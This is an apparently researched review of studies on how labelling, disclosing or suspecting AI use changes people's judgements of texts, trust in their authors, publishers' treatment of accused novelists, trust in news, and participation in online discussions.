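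*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) found that participants were less satisfied with text when they thought AI was involved, and thought less effort had gone into it, but judged its originality, trustworthiness and presentation to be the same. A single rating can hide this difference. The researchers had expected the largest penalty for news and the smallest for jokes, but the pattern was similar for all four types of content.

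The penalty is not obviously larger when the stakes are higher. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as less empathetic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) under an AI label, but just as easy to understand. The penalty was about the same when the label named a doctor working with AI. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, medical students rated all the exam questions highly, but rated them as slightly less relevant and less well worded when the label credited ChatGPT. A missing sense of artistic expression cannot explain a penalty for exam questions. Readers may also take the label as a hint that a text contains errors.

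Attitudes to AI explain some of the variation in how people respond to an AI label. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who found the same works less creative and less awe-inspiring when they were labelled as AI-made. PsyPost (2023) reports that in one of the experiments, the whole difference came from people who believe that creativity is uniquely human. *Defending humankind* interprets the bias as a defence of that belief. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under an AI label, while enthusiasts showed no such preference. But Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by familiarity with AI tools, which is not the same as approval of what they produce.

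### Ratings and money

People who rate a work lower do not necessarily pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half read that ChatGPT had written it, and the other half believed that Brown had. To measure how much people wanted to read the ending, the researchers asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up for it and how many minutes they would spend copying out text. A random draw set the real price, so nobody could gain by giving a false answer.

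The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations (SD). It also lowered the price people would pay by 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, and the time they would work by 1.7%, but both differences could be due to chance. The 37% who said they would have paid more for human writing did not do so, though they rated the AI-labelled story half an SD lower. The data rule out a fall in willingness to pay of more than 0.18 SD. However, everyone had already read half the story and probably wanted to know how it ended. A reader choosing a book in a shop doesn't have that reason to pay, and may also want friends to see that she supports human authors.

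In the lemons example, readers valued human-made works at 10 and machine-made ones at 2. If the works were equally good and believing a machine made them lowered their value by 6.2%, readers would value the machine-made ones at about 9.4, and no author would leave. So this belief alone is too weak to cause the collapse, at least if ratings are a rough guide to value. Most of the gap would have to come from machine-made works being worse. The penalty could matter more where many similar works compete and a slight preference decides which one a reader picks.

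### What repeated studies would settle

The penalty did not fade over the 15 months that Raj and colleagues studied, but their texts, labels and questions changed from one experiment to the next, so they could have missed a modest trend. The later experiments used different designs again, so they cannot settle whether the penalty is fading. Researchers could repeat one experiment every year with the same texts, the same labels and similar participants, adding some texts from the latest models. If ratings varied as much as Todasco and Cesare's, showing that a 6.2% penalty had halved between two years would take nearly 3,000 readers per label in each year.

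A steady decline in the penalty as people grew used to AI would suggest that much of it is a reaction to unfamiliarity. If the penalty persisted among people who use AI daily and think its writing is good, it would more likely mean that they value having a human maker for its own sake. Repeating the studies over time would also help explain why De Rooij found that the bias varies with age. He sees signs of a generational shift, but people may also change their minds as they get older, and a single round of data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

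The unlabelled group's ratings would be worth tracking too. If they fell towards those of the AI-labelled group while the human-labelled group's ratings stayed the same, readers would be starting to treat unlabelled work as machine-made. The disclosure penalty, measured against unlabelled work, would then shrink even though readers' opinion of AI writing had not improved.

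## What suspicion of AI use does to human authors

People who learn that AI was used in a work may also think less of its author. That can hurt her for longer than a poor rating for one text, because her name will be on her next work too.

### Admitting to AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

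Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed the output. This happened whether they disclosed by choice or because a rule required it. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

The researchers attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that somebody is doing a job properly. According to a passage that Glessmer (2025) quotes on her blog, people trusted a person who disclosed AI use even less than an AI that did the same task alone, so dislike of machines can't be the whole explanation. When a person admits using AI, others have to guess how much of the work she did herself, a question that doesn't arise when an AI works alone.

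The same researchers' follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three beliefs: that the way of working is normal, that the person is committed to the job, and that the result reflects their own judgement. Its example is a manager who says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Colleagues may find this unusual, suspect her of avoiding the work, and then doubt that the shortlist reflects her judgement. The results of an experiment and a replication fitted that sequence. But the sequence comes from a statistical model of people's answers, so it has the same weakness as Raj and colleagues' calculation about authenticity.

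Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance by running a detector. An author who has used AI can therefore admit it and certainly lose some trust, or stay silent and risk losing more. Suppose she would lose 18% of her readers' trust by admitting it and 27% (a figure chosen for illustration) if she were exposed. She would then lose less on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure was above 18/27, or two in three. Few authors face odds that high, since most readers cannot recognise AI-assisted text.

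*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) found that readers help to create this incentive. The study's 547 participants read an email or social media post in favour of remote work, then learned that the sender had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had left all the writing to AI. Participants found texts involving AI less trustworthy and authentic, and were less willing to rely on them. Yet they also thought it important that people disclose AI use.

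*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* more closely reproduces what happens when readers find out about AI use later. Its 261 Japanese participants rated an author, were told that AI had produced or edited a certain percentage of the text, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. They generally rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable the second time, though participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Asking for a second rating right after the disclosure may have encouraged people to change their answers.

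### Help that readers don't notice

AI help can have the opposite effect when readers don't know about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's paragraph, their bullet points, or only a rating of how strongly they agreed. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

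Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without any mention of AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. They also judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be richer and better educated. Writers whose own words had put them near the bottom of the range for confidence gained 18.3 points on that scale, compared with 2.6 points for those near the top.

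The AI also made writers' apparent opinions 4.5 points more extreme. Most writers said they did not want this, but a new group who were warned about it did not edit more or choose the AI's version less often. In a later experiment, the researchers had the system pick the draft closest to the writer's own position, which cut the exaggeration by more than half. But it also made writers seem less confident and clear than the usual AI drafts did, and the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%.

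To see whether these impressions affect behaviour, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them send any part of it to the author. The author would receive three times the amount sent and could return some, so sending more money showed more trust. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 0.58 pence when the AI had hardly changed how the writer came across, and 2.49 pence when it had changed this a great deal.

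Joos and colleagues found no such gain when they had models polish LinkedIn posts. On average, readers trusted the polished posts about as much as the originals, which may have left less to improve because they had already been published on a professional network. But readers gave higher trust ratings when the model received more detailed instructions, even when these included adding an idea that the author had neither supplied nor checked.

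An author who writes without AI may be competing with people who seem better informed than they are because they use it. Those who admit using AI lose at least part of that advantage.

### The Replicant Effect

Readers who know that AI use is common may suspect authors who have disclosed nothing. In 2019, before ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues ran experiments with the profiles of Airbnb hosts. When participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and people had written the rest, they trusted hosts less if the profiles seemed AI-written. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. According to Joos and colleagues, people had written every profile, so the hosts lost trust because of a false belief.

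Suspicion makes some authors stand out when readers believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. If readers think that everyone uses AI, suspicion gives them no reason to trust one author less than another. Horton and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures, where the AI penalty was larger when people saw both human and AI labels. Most websites, bookshops and social networks now contain such a mixture. The distrust might fade if readers came to assume that every author had AI help, but an author who had none would then get no credit for working without it.

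### Accusations in book reviews

*Is This Book AI-Generated?*, by the independent researcher Victor Dibia, looks for accusations of AI authorship that readers made unprompted in Amazon reviews. In February and March 2026, Dibia collected reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, including 863 critical reviews with one to three stars. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book. Dibia counted reviews that scored at least 5 out of 10 as accusations and checked all of these himself.

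| Category | Critical reviews | Alleging AI authorship | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

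The 4.4% is a share of critical reviews, mostly ones that other customers had voted helpful, so the share of all reviews must be much lower. The software also made mistakes. Neither of the two self-help reviews contains an accusation of AI use, and one dates from 2018. The figure for books on generative AI is based on only 37 reviews, so its margin of error runs from about 22% to 51%. All 13 accusations in that group concern just three books.

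Accusations of AI use may be correct more often for books on generative AI, since many of these books are self-published and AI-generated books may be more common among them. But the subject itself also seems to make reviewers suspect AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI or machine learning also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books on gardening, history and self-help.

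Some reviewers use "AI-generated" as an insult for writing they find generic. Of the 36 real accusations, seven offered no evidence, and most of the others pointed to style, shallow content or bad writing, which human authors can also produce. Four reviewers described visible traces of AI, such as odd pictures in a colouring book, and three said that the author did not seem to exist. Both kinds of claim are easier to check, and they are stronger when several reviewers make them independently. Dibia found eight books with at least two accusations, and for four of them reviewers cited such evidence.

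In 2024 a reviewer described most of a 2018 book as AI-generated, and in 2025 another wrote that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT. Both accusations must be false, because the books came out years before ChatGPT existed. Their authors could point to the publication dates, but an author whose first book appears now can't use that defence.

The accusations had no visible effect on sales. The accused books had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, slightly better than the 7.0 for the others. One of them, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its 18 critical reviews alleged AI authorship. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so his data would not include any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

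### Who attracts suspicion

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) use the term "perceptual harms" for what people suffer when others think they use AI, whether or not they do. In their experiments, participants who suspected a fictional freelance writer of using AI rated the writing lower and were less inclined to recommend hiring the writer. The evidence that some demographic groups suffer more than others was weaker. It is also possible that participants became suspicious because they already had a low opinion of the writing.

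In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the penalty for disclosing AI use depends on the author's race or gender. They gave 1,970 people the same human-written news article and varied the author's apparent race and gender. Half of the versions carried a note that AI tools had assisted. The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers found no significant difference by race or gender. With only about 110 readers per version, they could easily have missed a modest difference in such a small penalty.

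The researchers also had two AI models rate the article, since employers and schools increasingly use software to assess writing. Without the note disclosing AI help, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points higher than Asian ones, and Alibaba's Qwen rated women 0.13 points higher than men. These gaps mostly disappeared when the note was included, so disclosure lowered the favoured groups' ratings more.

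People writing in a second language are at particular risk of having their work wrongly flagged as AI-generated. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors at the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably.

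The bias seems to persist in some detectors but not others. In Visokay and colleagues' tests on old web pages, Open Pangram raised far more false alarms when a page mixed English with another language, while the commercial Pangram 4 raised almost none. Mixed-language pages are a rough substitute for essays by second-language writers, but the results suggest that a free detector may still wrongly flag these writers' work more often than a paid one does.

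The same writers have much to gain from AI help if readers don't notice it. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high when AI had helped. Writers risk losing trust if they disclose the help, but they may seem less educated than they are if they write without it.

### Three withdrawn novels

An accusation of AI use in a review may do little harm to a bestseller, but a publisher that suspects AI use can end an author's contract. In March 2026, Hachette Book Group cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and discontinued the British one. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, *The New York Times* said the book appeared to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use.

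Ballard had originally self-published the book. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had been raising alarms about the book's prose for months. According to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette acted only after *The New York Times* presented it with evidence, and then did so within a day. Hachette said it had carried out a thorough review and cited its commitment to original storytelling. The publishing researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that such limits on AI tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle".

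Ballard said that her writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used AI without her knowledge. She said she was taking legal action, and she deleted her social media accounts. A detector cannot show whether she was responsible for the AI use, because it analyses only the text.

Two later disputes remain publicly unresolved. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, won a two-book deal, reportedly worth $2.4 million, after 14 publishers bid for his first crime novel. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes how his agents withdrew the manuscript in July 2026. They said his account had changed in some respects and that they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use. Falade said the story and voice were his own, and offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages as proof.

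In November 2026, an agent withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. According to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a British publisher had run the book through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged it as possibly AI-generated. Offers from Germany, the Netherlands and Italy then reportedly fell through. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in casting doubt on detectors. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) confirms that Mertens denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it.

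Publishers have a commercial reason to act on an unproven suspicion of AI use. American copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, as SmarterArticles points out, so a publisher might pay for a novel that others could legally copy. Detectors offer only limited reassurance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites tests on literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of the text a model wrote on request, but only 3% after the model was trained further on an author's own books. A publisher that relies on detectors will catch careless users but miss determined ones, and will occasionally accuse an author who used no AI.

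New authors are the most vulnerable. All three writers were new to major publishers, and none had a long list of earlier books that might have led readers or editors to trust their word. In the lemons example, a newcomer had to accept low returns until readers learned her name. These cases suggest that a newcomer may also lose the contract that would have made her known.

### Writing to avoid suspicion

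Some authors, such as Cable, already leave imperfections in their writing on purpose because they expect suspicion. Her example does not show how common this is, and it is unclear whether it works. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study took flawless grammar as a sign of AI, but some of Dibia's Amazon reviewers cited bad grammar and poor editing as evidence of it. A deliberate mistake could therefore reassure one reader and make another suspicious.

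## Whether AI-generated content lowers trust in news and other sources

Suspicion of AI use hurts the suspected author. It may also make people trust every source less, as the collapse view predicts, or turn to sources they already know, as the adaptation view predicts. In an experiment, readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* trusted the paper slightly less but visited it slightly more, which partly supports both views.

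### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17,199 people who took a short picture quiz at the invitation of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The newspaper is Germany's largest apart from the tabloids, and had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, it invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors through a pop-up window. One of the four researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at the newspaper.

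Each reader was randomly assigned one of two quizzes. In the first, readers saw three pairs of news pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to say which was AI-generated. In the second, readers saw the same real photographs alongside the originals that the researchers had altered to make the AI images, and had to say in which countries the pictures were taken. Only the first group found out how hard it is to recognise a fake. They got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The other group got 88% right.

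Readers who took the AI quiz were 0.31 SD more concerned about misinformation than the comparison group. Most readers were already very worried, averaging about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, so this was a rise of only 0.2 points. Quiz takers also had about 0.05 SD less trust in all six sources they were asked about: the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF (treated as one), the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok. For the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which scored 2.91 out of 3 in the comparison group, the fall was 0.02 points.

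An earlier version by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) put the fall in trust at 0.1 SD. Both figures are tiny, and they probably describe the same answers. Trust in each source fell by 0.04 to 0.07 SD. People's average scores across the six sources vary less than their scores for any one source, so the same fall is about 0.09 SD when measured against that narrower spread.

The researchers could also see how about 6,000 of the participants used the newspaper's website. They measured how each reader's daily visits changed after the quiz, then compared the change between the two groups. In the first three days, people who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more visits than they otherwise would have, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The extra visits were mainly to political and economic news, and visits to sports news did not increase. Readers did not click on more articles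 about AI, so curiosity about the quiz's subject does not explain the rise.

The AI quiz also reduced cancellations. After five months, about 2.9% of subscribers who had taken it had cancelled, compared with about 4.1% in the other group, a fall of almost a third. The researchers estimate such an improvement would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. But the result depends on fewer than 40 cancellations among 6,158 subscribers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than a third.

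### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante told Nieman Lab that he began with an economist's hunch that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable" (excerpted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*). The model he and his colleagues built on this hunch assumes that readers want accurate information and prefer outlets that make smaller errors. In the model, generative AI raises an outlet's error by Δ, or by only αΔ if the outlet checks its material well, where α is the fraction of the added error that it lets through.

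Suppose, purely for illustration, that the typical error is 2 for a newspaper and 5 for a social media feed, and that demand for the newspaper rises with the ratio of the feed's error to the newspaper's, which is 2.5. AI fakes then add 4 to the feed's error, raising it to 9. If the newspaper checks no better than the feed, its own error rises to 6, the ratio falls to 1.5, and demand for the newspaper falls. If the newspaper stops three-quarters of the added error, its error rises only to 3, and the ratio rises to 3. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less than before, but they have more reason to read it because the feed is now three times as unreliable.

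In general, demand for the newspaper rises if

(5 + Δ) / (2 + αΔ) > 5/2, which means α < 2/5.

The newspaper therefore gains only if it lets through less than two-fifths of the new error, however much there is. Outlets that let through more lose both trust and readers. In an extended version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on checking, and the best outlets spend more and can charge more. They avoid the lemons problem in the same way a known author does, because readers know which outlet they are reading.

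The experiment fits the model but does not confirm it. The newspaper's accuracy did not change during the experiment, and readers learned only about their own weakness. They may have gone back to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* partly because it had shown them the problem. The same quiz from a university might have raised visits less.

Readers also did not become more selective about whom they trusted, although Simon and Altay had thought they might. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about as many standard deviations as trust in *Bild* or X. If readers became more selective at all, it was in what they read. The researchers could see visits to only one newspaper, so they do not know whether participants read less elsewhere or read more news of every kind.

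### How far the result extends

About 94% of the participants were subscribers, so they had already chosen a source, and nearly all of them trusted it. The collapse view is most worrying for people without a trusted source, and the experiment provides little evidence about them. Even among the tracked readers, the clear rise in visits came from heavy users of the site. Light readers showed no increase on average, but they visited so rarely that the researchers could not have detected a rise of 2.5%, or even of 10%.

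The quiz was also a four-minute warning, which is very different from years of reading a web full of AI-generated pages. Its effect on visits faded quickly, and 16 to 20 days later the extra visits were too few to distinguish from chance. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people to look for longer-run effects, and found no increase in concern about misinformation or change in trust. The survey was large enough to rule out a lasting rise in concern of more than about 0.1 standard deviations, but not a lasting fall in trust of 0.05 standard deviations.

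This makes the cancellations puzzling, because the gap between the groups grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months to 1.2 after five, long after the extra visits had stopped. Perhaps people remember a reason to keep a subscription only when it comes up for renewal. The growth in the gap could also be due to chance, since so few people cancelled.

The AI quiz had no measurable effect on how much readers said they were willing to pay, even though more of them kept paying. An editor relying only on a survey would have seen slightly lower trust and no commercial benefit, and might have decided to stop talking about fakes.

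A second, much larger trial could settle some of these questions. The same team planned to divide *Süddeutsche Zeitung* subscribers into three groups in September 2025, according to *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' experiments. One group would get an email with an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, another an email with a different news story, and the third no email. The entry shows that the researchers raised the planned number of subscribers from about 100,000 to about 150,000 and marked the trial as completed in October 2025, but it lists no results.

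With 50,000 people in each group, the second trial could measure cancellations far more precisely than the first. It would also show the effect of sending such a warning to everyone on a newspaper's list, including people who ignore it, whereas the first experiment covered only people who chose to take a quiz. But the second trial's main outcomes are browsing and subscribing, so it may not show whether the article made anyone better at recognising a deepfake.

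### Whether warnings improve judgement

A useful warning would make people reject more false stories without rejecting more true ones. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of Doubt* with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce a fake news report, with a photograph, of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group watched a video about using the same tools to make art (a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes), and a third group saw no video.

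Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four AI-generated and false, and said whether each event had happened. The odds of calling an item false were 1.16 times as high in the group that had watched the disinformation video as in the group that saw no video. Since people called about half of the items false, that is a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was similar for genuine and false items.

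To measure judgement separately from general suspicion, Tulin and colleagues used an index from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of false items called false) − *z*(share of true items called false),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who cannot tell true from false scores 0, even if she calls nearly everything false. The average was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video, a difference well within chance. Across all participants it was 0.15, which corresponds to being right about 53% of the time. The warning had made people more suspicious but no better at judging.

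Extra suspicion does more harm outside the laboratory, where far fewer than half of news stories are false. Suppose 5% are false, and a warning raises the rejection rate by 4 percentage points for true and false stories alike. Of 1,000 stories, people would reject two more false ones and 38 more true ones.

The evidence for extra suspicion is not strong, though. The main test treats more than 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, and this can make a small difference look more certain than it is. When the researchers instead calculated one suspicion score for each person, the three groups did not differ reliably. The art video's effect fell between those of the other two conditions and was not clearly different from either, so it is unclear whether any extra suspicion came from the threatening message or just from the reminder of what AI can do. In their comments,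 most people who had watched the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

The video also gave no advice on how to recognise a fake. Tulin and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings did improve judgement, because they lowered people's belief in true news somewhat but lowered their belief in false news more. Tulin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025), which found that people are already better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. If so, campaigns that help people recognise reliable news may do more good than further warnings about fakes.

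A warning can make people look for help instead of merely doubting. Huber (2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were willing to pay more for a fact-checking service after learning how likely they personally were to fall for fake news. Most had overestimated their ability to tell true from false. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz also showed readers their own mistakes, and concern and visits to the newspaper both rose more among those who found it hard. The researchers did not assign the difficulty at random, so other differences between these readers could explain that pattern. The Canadian participants watched a video about what a machine can do and were not then offered a source to turn to. These differences may explain why the quiz takers turned to a newspaper while the Canadian participants were left doubtful, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of warning.

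### What people say about AI and news

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of online research notes.

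On average, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 67% with news made by people. People in all nine countries preferred human involvement, and discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). At the leading American newspapers that Russell and colleagues examined, AI-written text was most common in opinion pieces.

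The answers have hardly changed since the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries. Its figures are taken here from the publishers' association Digital Content Next.

| How the news is made | Comfortable, 2025 (six countries) | Comfortable, 2026 (nine countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by people | 62% | 67% |
| Mostly by AI, with human oversight | 21% | 19% |
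| Entirely by AI | 12% | 12% |

The researchers treat differences of two points or less as meaningless. The larger rise in the first row may partly reflect the three added countries. In 2025, 43% were comfortable with news that journalists produced with some help from AI, so even limited help put some people off. The University of Florida's *The impact of generative AI on perceived trust in news media* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an American survey of more than 1,200 people, who considered articles by AI and journalists together more trustworthy than articles by AI alone.

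Over the same year, the share of people using tools such as ChatGPT every week rose from 34% to 51% in the six countries with earlier data, and the share using them for news rose from 6% to 9%. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. But only 21% of users said they chose AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% mentioned faster or easier answers.

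Someone who rejects AI-made news but asks a chatbot what happened today isn't necessarily being inconsistent. The comfort question is about what newsrooms should publish, and a chatbot's user may assume that reporters wrote the articles it summarises. People can also use something they don't fully trust because it saves time. Growing use is therefore poor evidence that people have come to trust AI. It is similarly hard to infer from low comfort that they would cancel a subscription over it. Abel and Johnson found a similar gap between how readers rated fiction and what they would pay for it.

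Trust is also high among users because people who distrust chatbots mostly don't ask them for news. In the Reuters Institute's other large survey, the *Digital News Report*, only 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots and 22% trusted news on social media (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). Among people who actively used chatbots for news, 44% trusted it (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*). Only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. This is a problem for the adaptation view, because people can rely on a familiar newspaper only if they notice where the information came from.

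Overall trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and iMEdD Lab reports falls of five percentage points or more in 19 of the 48 markets surveyed. The timing is consistent with the collapse view, but AI is not the only possible explanation. According to The Online Citizen, the institute identified other causes, including politicians' attacks on journalists and a wider loss of faith in institutions. The Philippines, Thailand, Peru and Poland had some of the largest falls, and all had unstable politics or divisive elections. Trust in the most widely used news brands held up better than overall trust in news, as the adaptation view would predict, but this could also be because people think better of the outlets they use than of news in general.

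### What long exposure would show

None of these studies measures the effect of living with AI-generated content for months or years. Even the 951-participant deepfake experiment in Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou's *After Deception* covered only a single session. Tulin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and suggest using records of what people saw on social media, which users could donate or platforms could provide under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

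A stronger study could change what people see, using a browser extension to vary the share of unlabelled AI-generated posts and articles in volunteers' feeds for six months. Every month, researchers would measure volunteers' trust in particular sources and their ability to tell true stories from false ones. They would also record visits to all news sites, not just one. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust as small as the 0.05 SD found in Germany, they would need about 6,300 people in each group to complete the study.

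If trust fell month after month in the high-exposure group while visits to every news site also fell, the collapse view would be right about news, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* result would look like a brief reaction to a quiz. If trust dipped and then recovered, people would be getting used to AI-generated content. Only the test of true and false stories could show whether they had learned to judge it or had stopped worrying. Participants who began without a newspaper they trusted would be the most informative. In the model, they too should move towards outlets that check their material, but they first have to find out which outlets do.

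## How online communities and their members respond

Members of online communities often write under pseudonyms, so they mostly have to trust that the others are people. If they lose that trust, they might post less, post differently or leave. In experiments so far, many people have suspected that AI was present but still posted about as much as people elsewhere.

### Suspicion and taking part

In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students chatted in nine discussion threads over four days. Three threads contained only people, three also had ordinary AI agents, and three had AI agents that played characters with their own background and writing style. Afterwards, 61% of students in the all-human threads thought that at least one participant was an AI, compared with 66% and 64% in the two kinds of thread with AI agents. Each thread had about 25 students,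 and a student who suspected just one participant counted towards the 61%, so the figure does not mean that students doubted most of what they read.

Students in every group wrote about two comments each, of about the same length, but the ordinary agents changed whom they talked to. In threads with those agents, students sent each other 0.35 replies per person, compared with 0.48 in the all-human threads, and sent another 0.32 to the AI. In the all-human threads, 63% of those who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in threads with ordinary agents and 21% in threads with characters. Yet the share who posted a second time was nearly the same in all three groups, at 55% to 58%, so the extra replies did not bring noticeably more people back.

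Suspicion was equally common in every group, so the experiment cannot show how much the students would have written without it. The conversation was also friendly and on a harmless subject, and being fooled had no consequences for the students.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 680 Americans discussed pets, oats and universal basic income in groups of five. Some groups had no AI help, and the others had one of four tools, such as a chatbot or suggested replies. In groups without AI, participants thought that 13.8% of the others were using it, compared with 38% to 44% in groups with AI. People with AI tools still wrote longer comments, averaging 29 words with the chatbot and 19 without AI.

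All four AI tools led to more "dislike" reactions from readers, and participants found the comments less informative and of lower quality in two of the four conditions. The researchers also think that AI-assisted comments lowered the quality of the human conversation that followed. But the tools changed the comments as well as people's suspicions, so longer and more generic writing alone may explain the poor ratings.

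Disclosing that a message is AI-generated may matter little when people mainly want arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that raised points nobody had mentioned, and found that labelling its messages as AI did not significantly change the bot's effects.

### Feeling heard by a machine

The source of a reply matters more to people who want sympathy. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises a 2024 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When replies were accurately labelled, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

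*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which AI wrote all the replies and researchers labelled them at random. People rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but gave them lower ratings the more they believed that the supposed human had used AI to edit them. Suspecting AI use may therefore make a reply seem less empathetic even when it is labelled as human, though a reply that seemed cold may also have made people suspect AI. People still chose human empathy when they had a choice.

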